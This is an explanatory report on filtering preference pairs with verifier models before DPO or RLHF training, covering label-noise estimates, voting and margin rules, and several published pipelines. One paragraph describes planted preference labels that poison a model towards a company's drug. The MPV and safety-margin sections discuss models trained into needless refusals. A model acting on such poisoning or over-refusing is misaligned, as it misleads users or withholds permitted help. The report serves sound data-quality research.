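# Filtering preference data with verifier models before training

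## What is preference data, and what goes wrong in it?

Preference data consist of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Developers use these pairs late in a language model's training, once it can write fluent text, to push it towards the answers people want. People supply many of the marks, and other language models supply the rest. Some marks are wrong, and some pairs teach the model nothing whichever response is marked chosen. One remedy is to have separate models, called verifiers, check each pair before training starts and to discard those that fail stated criteria such as factuality or safety. The model trained on the remaining pairs is called the target model.

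*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of strong preference from Anthropic-HH, a public set of human-labelled conversations from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt asks for a singer's home address. The chosen response refuses on the grounds that sharing it would be illegal and unethical. The rejected response gives an address, with a warning that it may be out of date. This pair works as intended, and few annotators would label it the other way round.

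### From pairs to a trained model

A mark gives only the winner. A reward model turns many such verdicts into scores: it gives a response a number meant to predict how much people would prefer it. The Bradley–Terry formula links scores to verdicts. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, slightly simplified, it reads

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

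where $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the score, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores, the margin, matters. A margin of 0 means a coin toss, a margin of 2 means that the first response should win 88% of the time, and a margin of 4 means 98%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the target model produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. The whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

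Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution to the reinforcement-learning problem: the best model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescales. Turned around, this expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, plus a term that depends on the prompt alone and so cancels in the margin. Putting that margin into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

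$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_c) - \hat r(x, y_r)\big)\Big], \qquad \hat r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the target model, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally a frozen copy of the target model from before preference training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the target model can move from that copy, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. The quantity $\hat r$ is a response's implicit reward, which is positive when training has made that response more likely.

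### Why a wrong label hurts

For each pair, a DPO training step raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The size of the push is proportional to a weight:

$$w = \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_r) - \hat r(x, y_c)\big)$$

The weight is large when the model ranks the rejected response above the chosen one. This is sensible when the labels are correct, because it concentrates training on the pairs the model still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when trained without the weight.

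The same mechanism gives a pair with a swapped label more weight as the model learns the right order, and so pushes harder against that order. At the start of training, the target model equals its reference copy, so every implicit reward is zero and every pair has weight 0.5. Suppose training then opens a gap of 2 between the implicit rewards of good and bad answers. A correctly labelled pair now has weight 0.12, and the same pair with its label swapped has weight 0.88, about seven times as much. At a gap of 4, the weights are 0.018 and 0.982, a ratio of about 55.

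If one label in ten is swapped in a batch of similar pairs, and the model cannot tell which, the correct and swapped labels pull the gap in opposite directions. These pulls balance at a gap of about 2.2, where learning stalls. With one label in four swapped, it stalls at about 1.1. A large model may get past this point by memorising the mislabelled pairs individually, but that is little better. Reward models have the same problem because their loss has the same form and weights each pair in the same way.

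One response is to keep the data and change how much weight each pair gets. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that each pair's label was flipped and shrinks the pair's weight accordingly. If that chance is 10%, the weight of the swapped pair at a gap of 4 drops from 0.98 to 0.12. At 50% the pair has no influence, and above 50% the update reverses direction. The method therefore depends on the estimate, much as filtering depends on the verifier. Xu and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gao, Alon and Metzler that a 10% increase in flipped labels can cut alignment performance by 30%, measured by how often the trained model's answers win comparisons.

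### What can be wrong with a pair

The simplest fault is a swapped label, where the worse response is marked as chosen. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2024) reports one in a conversation about dating. The user says board games are a great idea for a date and asks what else the assistant would recommend. The chosen response keeps talking about board games and offers to invent one. The rejected response suggests dancing, a hike, or cooking together.

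That pair comes from an exercise in which three members of the group's own laboratory relabelled 160 pairs from Anthropic-HH, half from its "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part. They could also choose "both are good" or "both are bad", which the original annotators could not, and they wrote down their reasons. From these notes, Yeh and colleagues identified six sources of unreliability, then counted how often each one caused two kinds of troublesome pair.

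| Source of unreliability | Pairs on which the relabellers disagreed | Pairs they agreed were both bad |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelling by the original annotator | 2% | 0% |
| Subjective question, or too little context | 28% | 0% |
| Different preference criteria | 29% | 25% |
| Different thresholds for the same criterion | 37% | 0% |
| Harmful suggestions in both responses | 0% | 39% |
| Misinformation or irrelevance in both responses | 4% | 36% |

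The 2% figure for plain mistakes doesn't show that they are rare. Relabellers agree with each other on obvious mistakes, so most of these fall outside both columns.

When both responses are bad, neither ordering is worth learning. In one of the harmful examples, a user asks whether to rob a neighbour's house late at night, and both responses discuss the practicalities. The original annotators still had to pick a winner. Training on that pair raises the probability of burglary advice whichever response is labelled the winner, so reversing the label, which repairs a swapped pair, doesn't help here.

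Sometimes the prompt is the problem. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, read 50 pairs that a committee of reward models had flagged and 50 that it had not, all from HelpSteer2, a dataset with human ratings. Many of the flagged prompts were bare greetings or vague questions, and some asked for a list of product descriptions without giving any product data. Responses to such prompts tend to be generic or invented. A prompt can also lack the context needed to choose between two responses. In one Anthropic-HH conversation, the user asks for more things to do in San Diego. One response suggests Legoland and the zoo, the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and nothing in the conversation shows which would suit the user.

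Near-identical responses leave even less to judge. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the prompt asks for help with an outdoor running routine. The chosen response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the rejected one asks what kind of program the user wants. The average margin across their reward models was 0.0027. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) trace some of these pairs to how developers built the dataset. In UltraFeedback, which uses GPT-4 to score responses, both responses in a pair sometimes have the same score, and the choice of winner can then be arbitrary. DPO still gives such a pair a weight of about 0.5, so training pushes the model towards incidental wording in the chosen response.

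Careful readers disagree about other pairs. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two cases. In one, a user wants to move a meeting to 10 AM and one response writes 2 PM, which is plainly an error. In the other, one response offers concrete help and the other offers empathy and reassurance, and reasonable annotators split. A label on the second pair records whose taste prevailed, so a verifier has no fact to check. Annotators can also share a criterion but apply it more or less strictly. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to a city who asks how to meet people and gets two rather useless replies. A strict annotator would reject both, while a lenient one would call the chosen reply slightly better.

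Finally, someone may plant bad pairs on purpose. Xu and colleagues list malicious alteration of annotations among the causes of flipped labels. For instance, whenever a prompt mentions a certain illness, a contributor might mark every response that recommends one company's drug as chosen. A small number of planted pairs could do more harm than their share of the data suggests, because they all push the model in the same direction, while honest mistakes vary and partly cancel out. None of the estimates below separates planted pairs from ordinary errors.

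### How common are the faults?

The most direct figures come from people rereading the data. In a study by Yeh and colleagues, three readers relabelled 160 Anthropic-HH pairs. The majority preferred the rejected response in 25% of pairs and called both responses bad in another 25%. Fewer than 5% had no majority. If that held for the whole dataset, about half of it would be either labelled backwards or not worth learning from. But the sample is so small that chance alone could move each 25% by about seven points, and all three readers came from one laboratory. They agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

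Agreement between annotators gives an indirect check on how often labels are wrong. Wang and colleagues quote an average of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and 72.6% among labellers at OpenAI. If every pair had a right answer, and researchers and crowd workers made mistakes independently and equally often, 63% agreement would mean that each group was wrong about a quarter of the time. The true error rate is presumably lower, because some of the disagreement is a matter of taste.

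The most commonly cited noise estimate for Anthropic-HH is 20 to 30%. Yeh and Li present it as a known amount and cite Wang and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on the dataset, each with the pairs in a different order, and averaged their margins. For about 25% of the pairs, the average margin was negative, meaning the models scored the rejected response higher even though they had trained on the opposite label. As a test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 relabel the validation pairs. It matched the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the largest margins, 54.4% of those with margins near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest margins. This is fair evidence that strongly negative margins often indicate swapped labels, but weaker evidence for the 25% figure, which includes pairs with margins just below zero, where GPT-4 agreed with the original label about half the time.

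Djuhera and colleagues ran a single reward model over five open datasets. In four of them (TuluDPO, ORPO, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2), its ranking matched the recorded order in only 70 to 80% of pairs. Agreement was higher in the fifth, which consists of programming answers with deliberately inserted bugs, perhaps because bugs are easier to spot than weak writing. The reward model had itself trained on UltraFeedback and Anthropic-HH, so it was not a fully independent check. HelpSteer2 contains ratings of single responses, which Djuhera and colleagues turned into pairs by averaging over five qualities, including verbosity. Some of the disagreement there may reflect the averaging rather than the raters.

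*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates of 3.58% for HelpSteer (the predecessor of HelpSteer2), 6.09% for UltraFeedback and 1.44% for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. These rates count individually labelled responses rather than pairs. In their experiments on these three datasets, Pan and colleagues label each response by whether its rating is above the dataset's median. The software library Cleanlab then flags labels that conflict with a classifier's confident predictions. Two responses can both be on the correct side of the median and still be in the wrong order as a pair, so 6% for UltraFeedback does not contradict the 20 to 30% disagreement that Djuhera and colleagues found in it. The same method flags 38.97% of Anthropic-HH and 47.77% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. Both datasets record comparisons,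 and a good answer that lost to a better one probably looks mislabelled when judged alone.

Apart from the human rereading and the agreement rates, all these figures measure disagreement between a label and a model, which does not prove the label wrong. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong and that a model judges 80% of pairs correctly, whether or not the label is right. The model will disagree with 26% of the labels, and more than two thirds of those labels will be right. If no labels were wrong, the model would still disagree with 20% of them. Yeh and Li concede that preference data have no ground truth for counting label errors, so they judge a cleaning method by the model trained on its output.

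## How does a verifier pipeline decide which pairs to keep?

In a verifier pipeline, developers collect or generate preference pairs, have verifiers score them, combine the scores into a verdict on each pair, handle the pairs that fail, record the reasons, and train the target model on the resulting data. The outcome depends mostly on what the verifiers score and where developers set the thresholds.

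### Where the pairs come from

The cheapest source of preference pairs is data that other people have already labelled. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from more than 40 public sources in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The verifiers confirm or overturn the existing labels.

Alternatively, the developer can have the target model write several responses to each prompt and use their scores to separate good responses from bad ones. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had the small open model Mistral-7B write four responses to each of 13,559 prompts, for a total of 54,236 responses. This approach concentrates training on what the target model already tends to write, but the developer must repeat the work for every new target model.

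Pairs can also come from two different models. *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan et al., 2025) takes the chosen response from a safer model and the rejected one from the model to be fixed. The label depends on which model wrote the response, so it is wrong whenever the safer model writes the worse one.

### Scoring responses or scoring pairs

A verifier can judge the two responses in a pair separately or compare them. Judging them separately exposes faults that both share. In the burglary pair described earlier, a safety verifier would fail both responses. A verifier that only compared them would pick one as better and might approve the pair.

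Direct comparison is better suited to catching a swapped label. Both responses in the board-games pair are harmless and contain nothing false, so checking each for safety and factuality would not reveal the swap. Comparing their helpfulness scores might, but only if the verifier uses its scale consistently. Liu and colleagues chose direct comparison because they combined human and model judgements and saw no practical way to make both use the same scale. They also shuffled the order in which the judging models saw the two responses.

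### Combining the scores

If a pipeline averages the scores from several verifiers, high scores on some criteria can hide a serious fault on another. A response that scores 10 for helpfulness, 10 for conciseness and 1 for factuality averages 7. A k-of-n rule instead keeps a pair only if at least k of the n verifiers approve it. When k equals n, a single rejection excludes the pair.

Yao and colleagues use three copies of Qwen3-8B to score each response from 1 to 10, one for helpfulness, one for factuality and one for conciseness. The pipeline labels a response desirable if all three scores are at least 7, undesirable if all three are at most 4, and discards everything else. A fourth copy looks for flaws in reasoning and facts, and can subtract up to 0.15 from all three scores. If the scores are whole numbers, this deduction can stop the pipeline from labeling a response desirable when its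 lowest score is 7, but not when it is 8.

Each added veto shrinks the dataset. With one evaluator, the pipeline kept 12,847 of the 54,236 responses, or 24%. With two it kept 5,203, and with three it kept 2,043. Adding the flaw-finder left 1,871, or 3.45%. Pairs are scarcer because each needs a desirable and an undesirable response to the same prompt. Only 614 prompts had both, and these yielded 742 pairs. Yao and colleagues therefore ran their main experiments with KTO, a training method that learns from single responses labelled good or bad.

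The rule also requires the variance of the three scores to be below 2.5. This condition should have little effect. Among whole-number scores from 7 to 10, only two combinations could fail it (7, 7, 10 and 7, 10, 10), and both pass if the variance is the plain average of the squared deviations. The same holds for scores from 1 to 4. Yet Yao and colleagues report that dropping the condition raised accepted responses from 1,871 to about 4,297, a larger difference than the published thresholds explain.

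A veto also makes the choice of criteria matter more. A conciseness evaluator, for example, may reject a correct mathematical derivation just because it is long. Mistral-7B's mathematics score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversational test questions, fell from 6.45 to 5.70 after training on the filtered data. Yao and colleagues name the conciseness evaluator as a possible cause, along with a shortage of mathematical prompts. But training with DPO on a standard, unfiltered dataset lowered the score even more, to 4.70, so the veto can't be the whole explanation.

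A rule can also treat an objection differently from an abstention. *MIRA* (2026), a method for training video generators, uses three automatic judges that can each vote for a video, vote against it, or abstain. A video qualifies as chosen with at least two votes in favour and none against, and as rejected with at least two against and none in favour. The pipeline forms a pair only if a prompt has exactly one video of each kind, and otherwise discards all the videos for that prompt. This is stricter than an ordinary two-of-three rule, under which two votes would outweigh a single objection, but it still allows one judge to abstain.

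### MPV: four criteria and a k-of-n rule

MPV, from the ICLR 2026 paper *Fault-Tolerant Preference Alignment via Multi-Agent Verification*, is the design that most closely matches this report's subject. It uses specialised verifiers for factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and a k-of-n rule keeps only the pairs that several of them approve. The paper calls the resulting data a Verified Preference Dataset and trains the target model, Qwen2-7B, on it with ordinary DPO. It calls the combination Verified DPO and tests it on safety, summarisation, factual questions and biomedical questions.

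According to the abstract, filtering consistently reduced over-refusal (declining harmless requests) and made training more robust to noisy labels. Stricter consensus thresholds brought trade-offs in factual coverage (presumably how many relevant facts the answers contain) and calibration (how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy), which varied by dataset. The abstract also reports a theoretical result that, under mild assumptions, consensus can exponentially reduce the share of corrupted pairs while discarding more data. The effect sizes, the value of k and the retention rate are unavailable, so it is impossible to tell whether the gains were large or whether a simpler filter would have produced them.

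The drop in over-refusal is the more surprising result because helpfulness is not one of the four named criteria. A polite refusal is usually safe, inoffensive and free of false claims, so a pair that rewards a needless refusal could pass checks for factuality, safety and ethics. The trustworthiness verifier may reject such pairs, or the discarded pairs may have contained unusually many refusals for some other reason.

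A k-of-n vote can admit a bad pair when each verifier checks a different criterion. Suppose four verifiers check factuality, safety, ethics and trustworthiness, and k is 3. A pair whose chosen response is false but safe, ethical and apparently trustworthy gets three approvals and enters the dataset, even though the factuality verifier correctly rejected it. Setting k to 4 prevents this, but then one mistaken rejection is enough to lose a sound pair. A developer can avoid both problems by assigning several verifiers to each criterion, taking a k-of-n vote within each, and requiring a pair to pass on every criterion.

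### A minimum margin and a limit on risk

Counting votes discards information when verifiers give numerical scores. Arif and colleagues filter safety pairs with two thresholds on a risk score $S$, where higher means more dangerous. For a pair with rejected response $y_r$ and chosen response $y_c$, they require

$$|S(y_r) - S(y_c)| > \tau_{\text{margin}} \quad \text{and} \quad S(y_c) < \tau_{\text{winner}}$$

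The margin rule removes pairs whose responses are about equally risky. The absolute limit removes pairs whose chosen response is too risky, no matter how much riskier the other response is. The following three example pairs show what happens when both thresholds are set at 0.3.

| Risk of rejected response | Risk of chosen response | Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 | Keep |
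| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Drop: the chosen response is too risky |
| 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 | Drop: the margin is too small |

The middle pair shows why a margin is not enough. Its label is correct, since the preferred response has a risk score of 0.55 and the rejected one has 0.95, but training on the pair would make a fairly toxic response more likely.

In their toxicity experiments, Arif and colleagues set the margin at 0.3 and the limit on the chosen response at 0.5. They generated 25 responses per prompt from each model, scored them with Google's Perspective API, and chose the least toxic one from the safer model. For gender bias, they required a margin of 0.1. For harmful requests, they kept a pair only if LlamaGuard-3, a safety classifier, rated the chosen response safe and the rejected one unsafe, which applies both the margin and the limit in a single test.

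The formula uses the absolute value of the difference in risk, so a pair with its label backwards can still have a large enough margin. For example, with a minimum margin of 0.3 and a risk limit of 0.5 for the chosen response, a pair passes both tests if the rejected response has a risk of 0.10 and the chosen one 0.45. This can't happen when both thresholds are 0.3, because the rejected response would need a risk below zero. Backwards pairs are probably rare in these experiments, since the chosen response is the safest of 25, but a developer applying the formula to public data should remove the absolute value.

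A safety margin also removes every pair in which both responses are safe, including most pairs about cooking, grammar or running routines, where one answer is just more useful than the other. If no other training data covers usefulness, the target model trains only on contrasts between risky and safe answers and might become too quick to refuse. The rule should therefore apply only to the safety portion of a dataset, with a different rule for the rest.

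### Why prefer a wide margin?

Outside safety, there is a statistical argument for margins. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, start from the fact that most datasets record a single verdict per pair. Suppose a fraction $p$ of people would prefer the chosen response, and let $m$ be the margin that the reward model currently assigns. With everybody's verdict on record, the loss for this pair would be

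$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

With one verdict it is just $-\log \sigma(m)$, as though everybody agreed. The two differ by $(1-p)m$. Lin and colleagues square this error and average it over the dataset, which gives

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1 - \mathbb{E}[p])^2\big]\cdot \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

The bracketed term is small when people agree strongly on most pairs ($\mathbb{E}[p]$ near 1) and the level of agreement varies little from pair to pair (low variance). Pairs with wide margins should have both properties, so the advice is to keep them.

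The derivation multiplies the two averages as if $p$ and $m$ were independent, but Lin and colleagues estimate $p$ from $m$, so a wider margin shrinks the bracket and enlarges the other factor. If $p$ is exactly $\sigma(m)$, the error $(1-p)m$ grows until the margin reaches about 1.3, then falls. The argument is stronger if it is based on how strongly each pair pushes the model. A single verdict pushes with strength $1 - \sigma(m)$, while the full range of opinion would push with strength $p - \sigma(m)$. The excess is $1-p$ at any margin, which is 0.05 for a pair on which 95% of people agree and 0.45 for one on which 55% do.

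Collecting more verdicts would also reduce the error, but it would take a great many. Lin and colleagues calculate that when opinion on a pair splits evenly, estimating $p$ to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence takes 97 verdicts on that pair.

Lin and colleagues train a first reward model on all the data, compute the absolute difference between its scores for the two responses in each pair, sort the pairs by this "preference difference", and keep the top share. On Anthropic-HH, the best share was between 40% and 60% for the three models they tested. For Llama-2-7B trained by reinforcement learning, GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 90% of the time after filtering, against 80% with all the data and 80% with a random subset. With DPO, the figures were 74%, 67% and 62%. They report the best share for each method, which inflates the results a little,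 but the random subsets had the same advantage and still did worse. Performance fell when they kept less than about half of the data. They suspect that the model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

The preference difference, like the safety margin, ignores the sign, so a pair with a margin of −4 ranks as high as one with a margin of +4, even though strongly negative margins often indicate swapped labels. In Lin and colleagues' check of 512 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label for 83% of pairs in the fifth with the largest differences and fewer than half in the fifth with the smallest. The filter does find pairs with better labels, but roughly one in six of the pairs it ranks highest may still have swapped labels. Ranking by the signed margin would put those pairs last.

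A wider margin between the preferred and rejected responses does not always produce a better model. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) sampled 200 responses per prompt, scored them with a reward model, and trained models on 21 combinations of high- and low-scoring responses. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2, which measures instruction following. When the preferred response scored two standard deviations above the mean, the win rate was 34.6% with a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean and 48.2% with one two standard deviations below it. Pairing the best and worst of the 200 gave 43.1%. It also produced the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues take as a possible sign of overfitting. The worst response may also be so poor that the target model hardly needs to learn to avoid it. A developer with many candidates per prompt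 could therefore set an upper limit on the margin as well as a lower one.

### What to do with the pairs that fail

A pair that fails verification may still be useful. Depending on the fault, the developer can swap its label, give it less weight, repair one of the responses, or remove it.

| Fault | Remove | Swap the label | Give less weight | Repair a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped label | Stops the harm, loses the pair | Mends it | Reduces the harm | Unnecessary |
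| Both responses unsafe or false | Stops the harm | No help | Reduces the harm | Mends it if the new chosen response is sound |
| Nearly identical responses | Stops the noise | No help | Reduces the noise | Can create a real difference |
| Prompt too vague | Stops the noise | No help | Reduces the noise | No help unless the prompt changes too |
| Readers' tastes differ | Loses evidence about taste | No help | Can reflect how divided people are | No help |

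Removal is the safest choice when the verifier is unsure what is wrong. If the verifier is mistaken, removing the pair loses one sound example, while swapping its labels turns it into a harmful one. If a verifier puts the chance of a wrong label at 60%, swapping ten such pairs fixes six and spoils four, for a net gain of two. At 95%, the net gain is nine. It therefore makes sense to require more confidence for swapping than for removal. Liu and colleagues put some of their discarded pairs back with the labels swapped, and their reward models improved.

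A pipeline can also lower a pair's weight instead of removing it. *ROPO* (2024) weights each pair by its estimated quality and fixes the sum of the weights at the number of pairs the developer wants to keep. It uses no external models, so the quality estimate comes from the training process rather than a separate verifier. It also reduces the influence of pairs the model is very uncertain about. Lower weights suit doubtful labels, but not content that should never be in the data, because a pair that rewards burglary advice will still train the model, more slowly, to give such advice even at a tenth of the weight.

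Repairing a pair keeps its prompt, which is valuable when few other prompts cover the same topic. If the chosen response explains a treaty well but gives the wrong year, correcting the year preserves the explanation. But another model normally writes the correction, so the target model also learns from that model's style and mistakes. The repaired response should go through the verifiers again.

Choosing among these treatments requires knowing why the pair failed, which a single combined score doesn't show. A useful record contains each verifier's score, reason, version and instructions, along with the threshold and the treatment applied. Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should publish decisions on individual examples and the scoring instructions, because summary tables aren't enough for an independent audit. In their tests, when they replaced the default evaluator with Llama-3.1-70B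 and kept the same thresholds, the new selection overlapped with the original by only 71%.

Keeping every score on file also saves money, because a developer can try a new threshold without running the verifiers again. Yao and colleagues' pipeline took 13.8 hours of computing on an A100 graphics processor, only 0.6 of them for training.

### Filtering again during training

All the filters so far run before training begins, so their standard stays fixed while the target model improves. A response worth imitating at the start may be worse than what the model writes later. *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by filtering again before every pass through the data. The target model writes a new response to each prompt, and a reward model scores it alongside the chosen response. If the new response scores higher, the pair is permanently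 removed from the dataset. DPO then trains the target model on the remaining pairs.

The method considers only the chosen response. Morimura and colleagues reason that lowering the probability of one good answer does little damage because the model has many others, while raising the probability of a poor answer necessarily takes probability away from better ones. But the filter can fail to remove pairs in which the rejected response is as good as an excellent chosen one, and they acknowledge that considering the rejected response too might help.

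One lucky response from the target model is enough to eliminate a pair. Even so, results in the experiments were best when the response did not have to win by a minimum margin, and larger margins generally made them worse. Making the model's responses less random did not help either.

They also tested the method on prompts from Anthropic-HH. A quarter of the responses came from the dataset, and the starting model, which had 2.8 billion parameters, wrote the rest. After ordinary DPO, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers over those of the starting model 54% of the time on helpfulness prompts and 89% on harmlessness prompts. Filtering raised these figures to 63% and 94%. The models are small by current standards. The filter's reward model was trained on the same pairs it filtered, so the gains did not depend on a stronger outside verifier.

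### A developer's pipeline at full scale

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI, a Chinese developer, kept 26 million of their 40 million preference pairs (65%). Their pipeline prepares data for reward models, which are then used to train the target model, but the filtering problem is the same.

The team began with about a million pairs and worked in eight rounds. Human annotators checked some of the pairs under a strict protocol, using search engines to verify facts and running any code. Language models labelled the rest, using similar human-checked pairs in their prompts as examples. After each round, the team trained a reward model, found the human-checked pairs it got wrong, and looked for similar pairs to label next.

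The remaining tens of millions of pairs went through automatic checks. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's label, the pair stayed without further inspection. If it disagreed, a group of language models decided. Another check used a reward model trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair passed this check if that model agreed with the label and either the language models or the best reward model did too. About 5 million pairs passed this way without new labelling.

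A pipeline can remove many errors with little computation by accepting every pair on which one reward model agrees with the label. With the error rates assumed earlier (10% of labels wrong, and a model that judges 80% of pairs correctly), 74% of the pairs pass immediately, and fewer than 3% of those have wrong labels. That share would be higher if the reward model had learned the same mistakes that the labels contain.

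Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of the first stage mattered by training reward models on differently filtered versions of the first round's data. Filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving those models similar human-checked examples added 0.9 points. Human checking raised the score by 2.3 points over the starting reward model. Liu and colleagues suggest that the judging models they used in 2025 may have been too weak, so stronger verifiers might narrow the gap.

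## How does a verifier judge factuality, safety and ethics?

The rules for keeping a pair depend on scores, which a verifier can only assign by comparing each response with a reference. To judge factuality, it compares the response with evidence such as a medical record or search results. To judge safety, it usually uses a policy that lists what a response must not contain. To judge ethics, it uses a set of principles, which people may interpret differently or reject.

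### Checking facts one claim at a time

A long answer can be mostly true and still contain a serious error, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very useful. Most factuality verifiers split the response into claims, search for evidence on each claim, label it accordingly, and add up the labels. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1903" contains a true claim about her birthplace and a false one about the prize (she won it in 1911; the 1903 prize was in physics). The sentence's factual precision, the share of its claims that the evidence supports, is one half.

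Each step can go wrong. The split may produce a claim such as "she won it in 1903", which is useless as a search query. The search may miss the relevant page, so a true claim looks unsupported. The labelling model may mislabel a claim even when the evidence is good.

The procedure can also be slow. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* that VeriScore, a widely used checker, takes about two minutes per response. Checking ten responses to each of 4,000 prompts, one at a time, would take 55 days. They cut the time to under five seconds per response by running many of the steps in parallel, which would shorten the same job to a little over two days.

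### VERI-DPO: from claim labels to preference pairs

VERI-DPO shows the whole route from claim labels to a trained model. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, developed it for the part of a hospital discharge summary that describes what happened during the patient's stay. The evidence is the patient's own notes. The verifier gives each claim one of three labels, as in these examples:

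| Claim | Label | What the notes contain |
|---|---|---|
| The patient started antibiotics for pneumonia | Supported | Medication records and progress notes of the treatment |
| Creatinine (a measure of kidney function) improved after fluids | Not Addressed | Fluids and creatinine values, but no clear improvement |
| The patient had coronary bypass surgery | Not Supported | A contradiction, or a different procedure |

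"Not Supported" here means that the notes contradict the claim, so "contradicted" is used for it below.

The verifier is Med42-8B, a medical language model that the team trained further on claims labelled by clinicians. For each claim, it receives the most relevant sentences from the patient's notes and outputs a single-letter answer.

To build the pairs, the team took 72 patients and made 30 prompts for each, every prompt containing a selection of the patient's notes. The target model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote eight summaries for each of the 2,160 prompts. Each summary then received a utility score:

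$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2dn - 2m$$

Here $n_A$, $n_B$ and $n_C$ are the numbers of supported, contradicted and unaddressed claims, and $n$ is their total. The fraction of repeated text is $d$, and $m$ counts phrases about the summary itself rather than the patient. Three invented summaries, with no repetition or such phrases, show how the formula behaves:

| Summary | Supported | Contradicted | Not addressed | Precision | Utility |
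|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, one contradiction | 16 | 1 | 1 | 89% | 15.5 |
| Long, five contradictions | 11 | 5 | 2 | 61% | −2 |
| Short, no contradictions | 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5 |

Precision ranks the short summary first, although it leaves out most of the hospital stay. The utility score ranks it well below the long summary with one contradiction, mainly because every supported claim earns a point. Beyond twelve claims, adding a claim that will be either supported or contradicted still raises the expected score if its chance of contradiction is below one in four.

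A prompt yields a pair only if two of its summaries meet four conditions:

1. The chosen summary's utility is at least 2 points higher.
2. The two summaries differ by no more than six claims.
3. The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled contradicted, and at most one with a strict error flag.
4. The rejected summary has at least one strict error flag.

A claim gets the strict flag when the verifier's raw score for "contradicted" exceeds its scores for both other labels by more than 0.8. In the table, the two long summaries could form a pair if the worse one contained a claim with that flag. The short one could not pair with either, because it has 14 fewer claims. Of all the prompts, 1,513 (70%) yielded a pair. On average, the verifier labelled 0.5 claims as contradicted in the chosen summary and 4.8 in the rejected one.

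### How can a flag that is usually wrong still help?

The strict flag is inaccurate. In a check on patients outside the training set, about 29% of flagged claims were contradicted, compared with about 8% of all claims, so deleting every flagged claim would mostly remove sound text. The flag also caught only 18% of the real contradictions.

Ranking whole summaries requires less accuracy than judging single claims. By the same figures, an unflagged claim has about a 7% chance of being contradicted, and a flag raises that chance by 22 percentage points. The rejected summary has on average 4.3 more claims labelled contradicted than the chosen one. If those labels are about as accurate as the strict flag, the rejected summary contains roughly one more real contradiction. DPO can learn from that difference over 1,513 pairs because random false alarms don't push the model in a consistent direction.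 The errors would not average out if the verifier misread the same kind of claim every time.

The strict flag may also matter less than the four conditions suggest. Liu, Ni and colleagues trained models on four versions of the pairs, three times each, using the same prompts:

| How the pairs were built | Contradicted claims, mining verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
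| Full method | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.018 |
| Random pairs with random labels | 10.3% | 10.2% | 0.084 |
| Without conditions 3 and 4 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 0.008 |
| Without the coverage, repetition and length controls | 1.6% | 8.6% | 0.090 |

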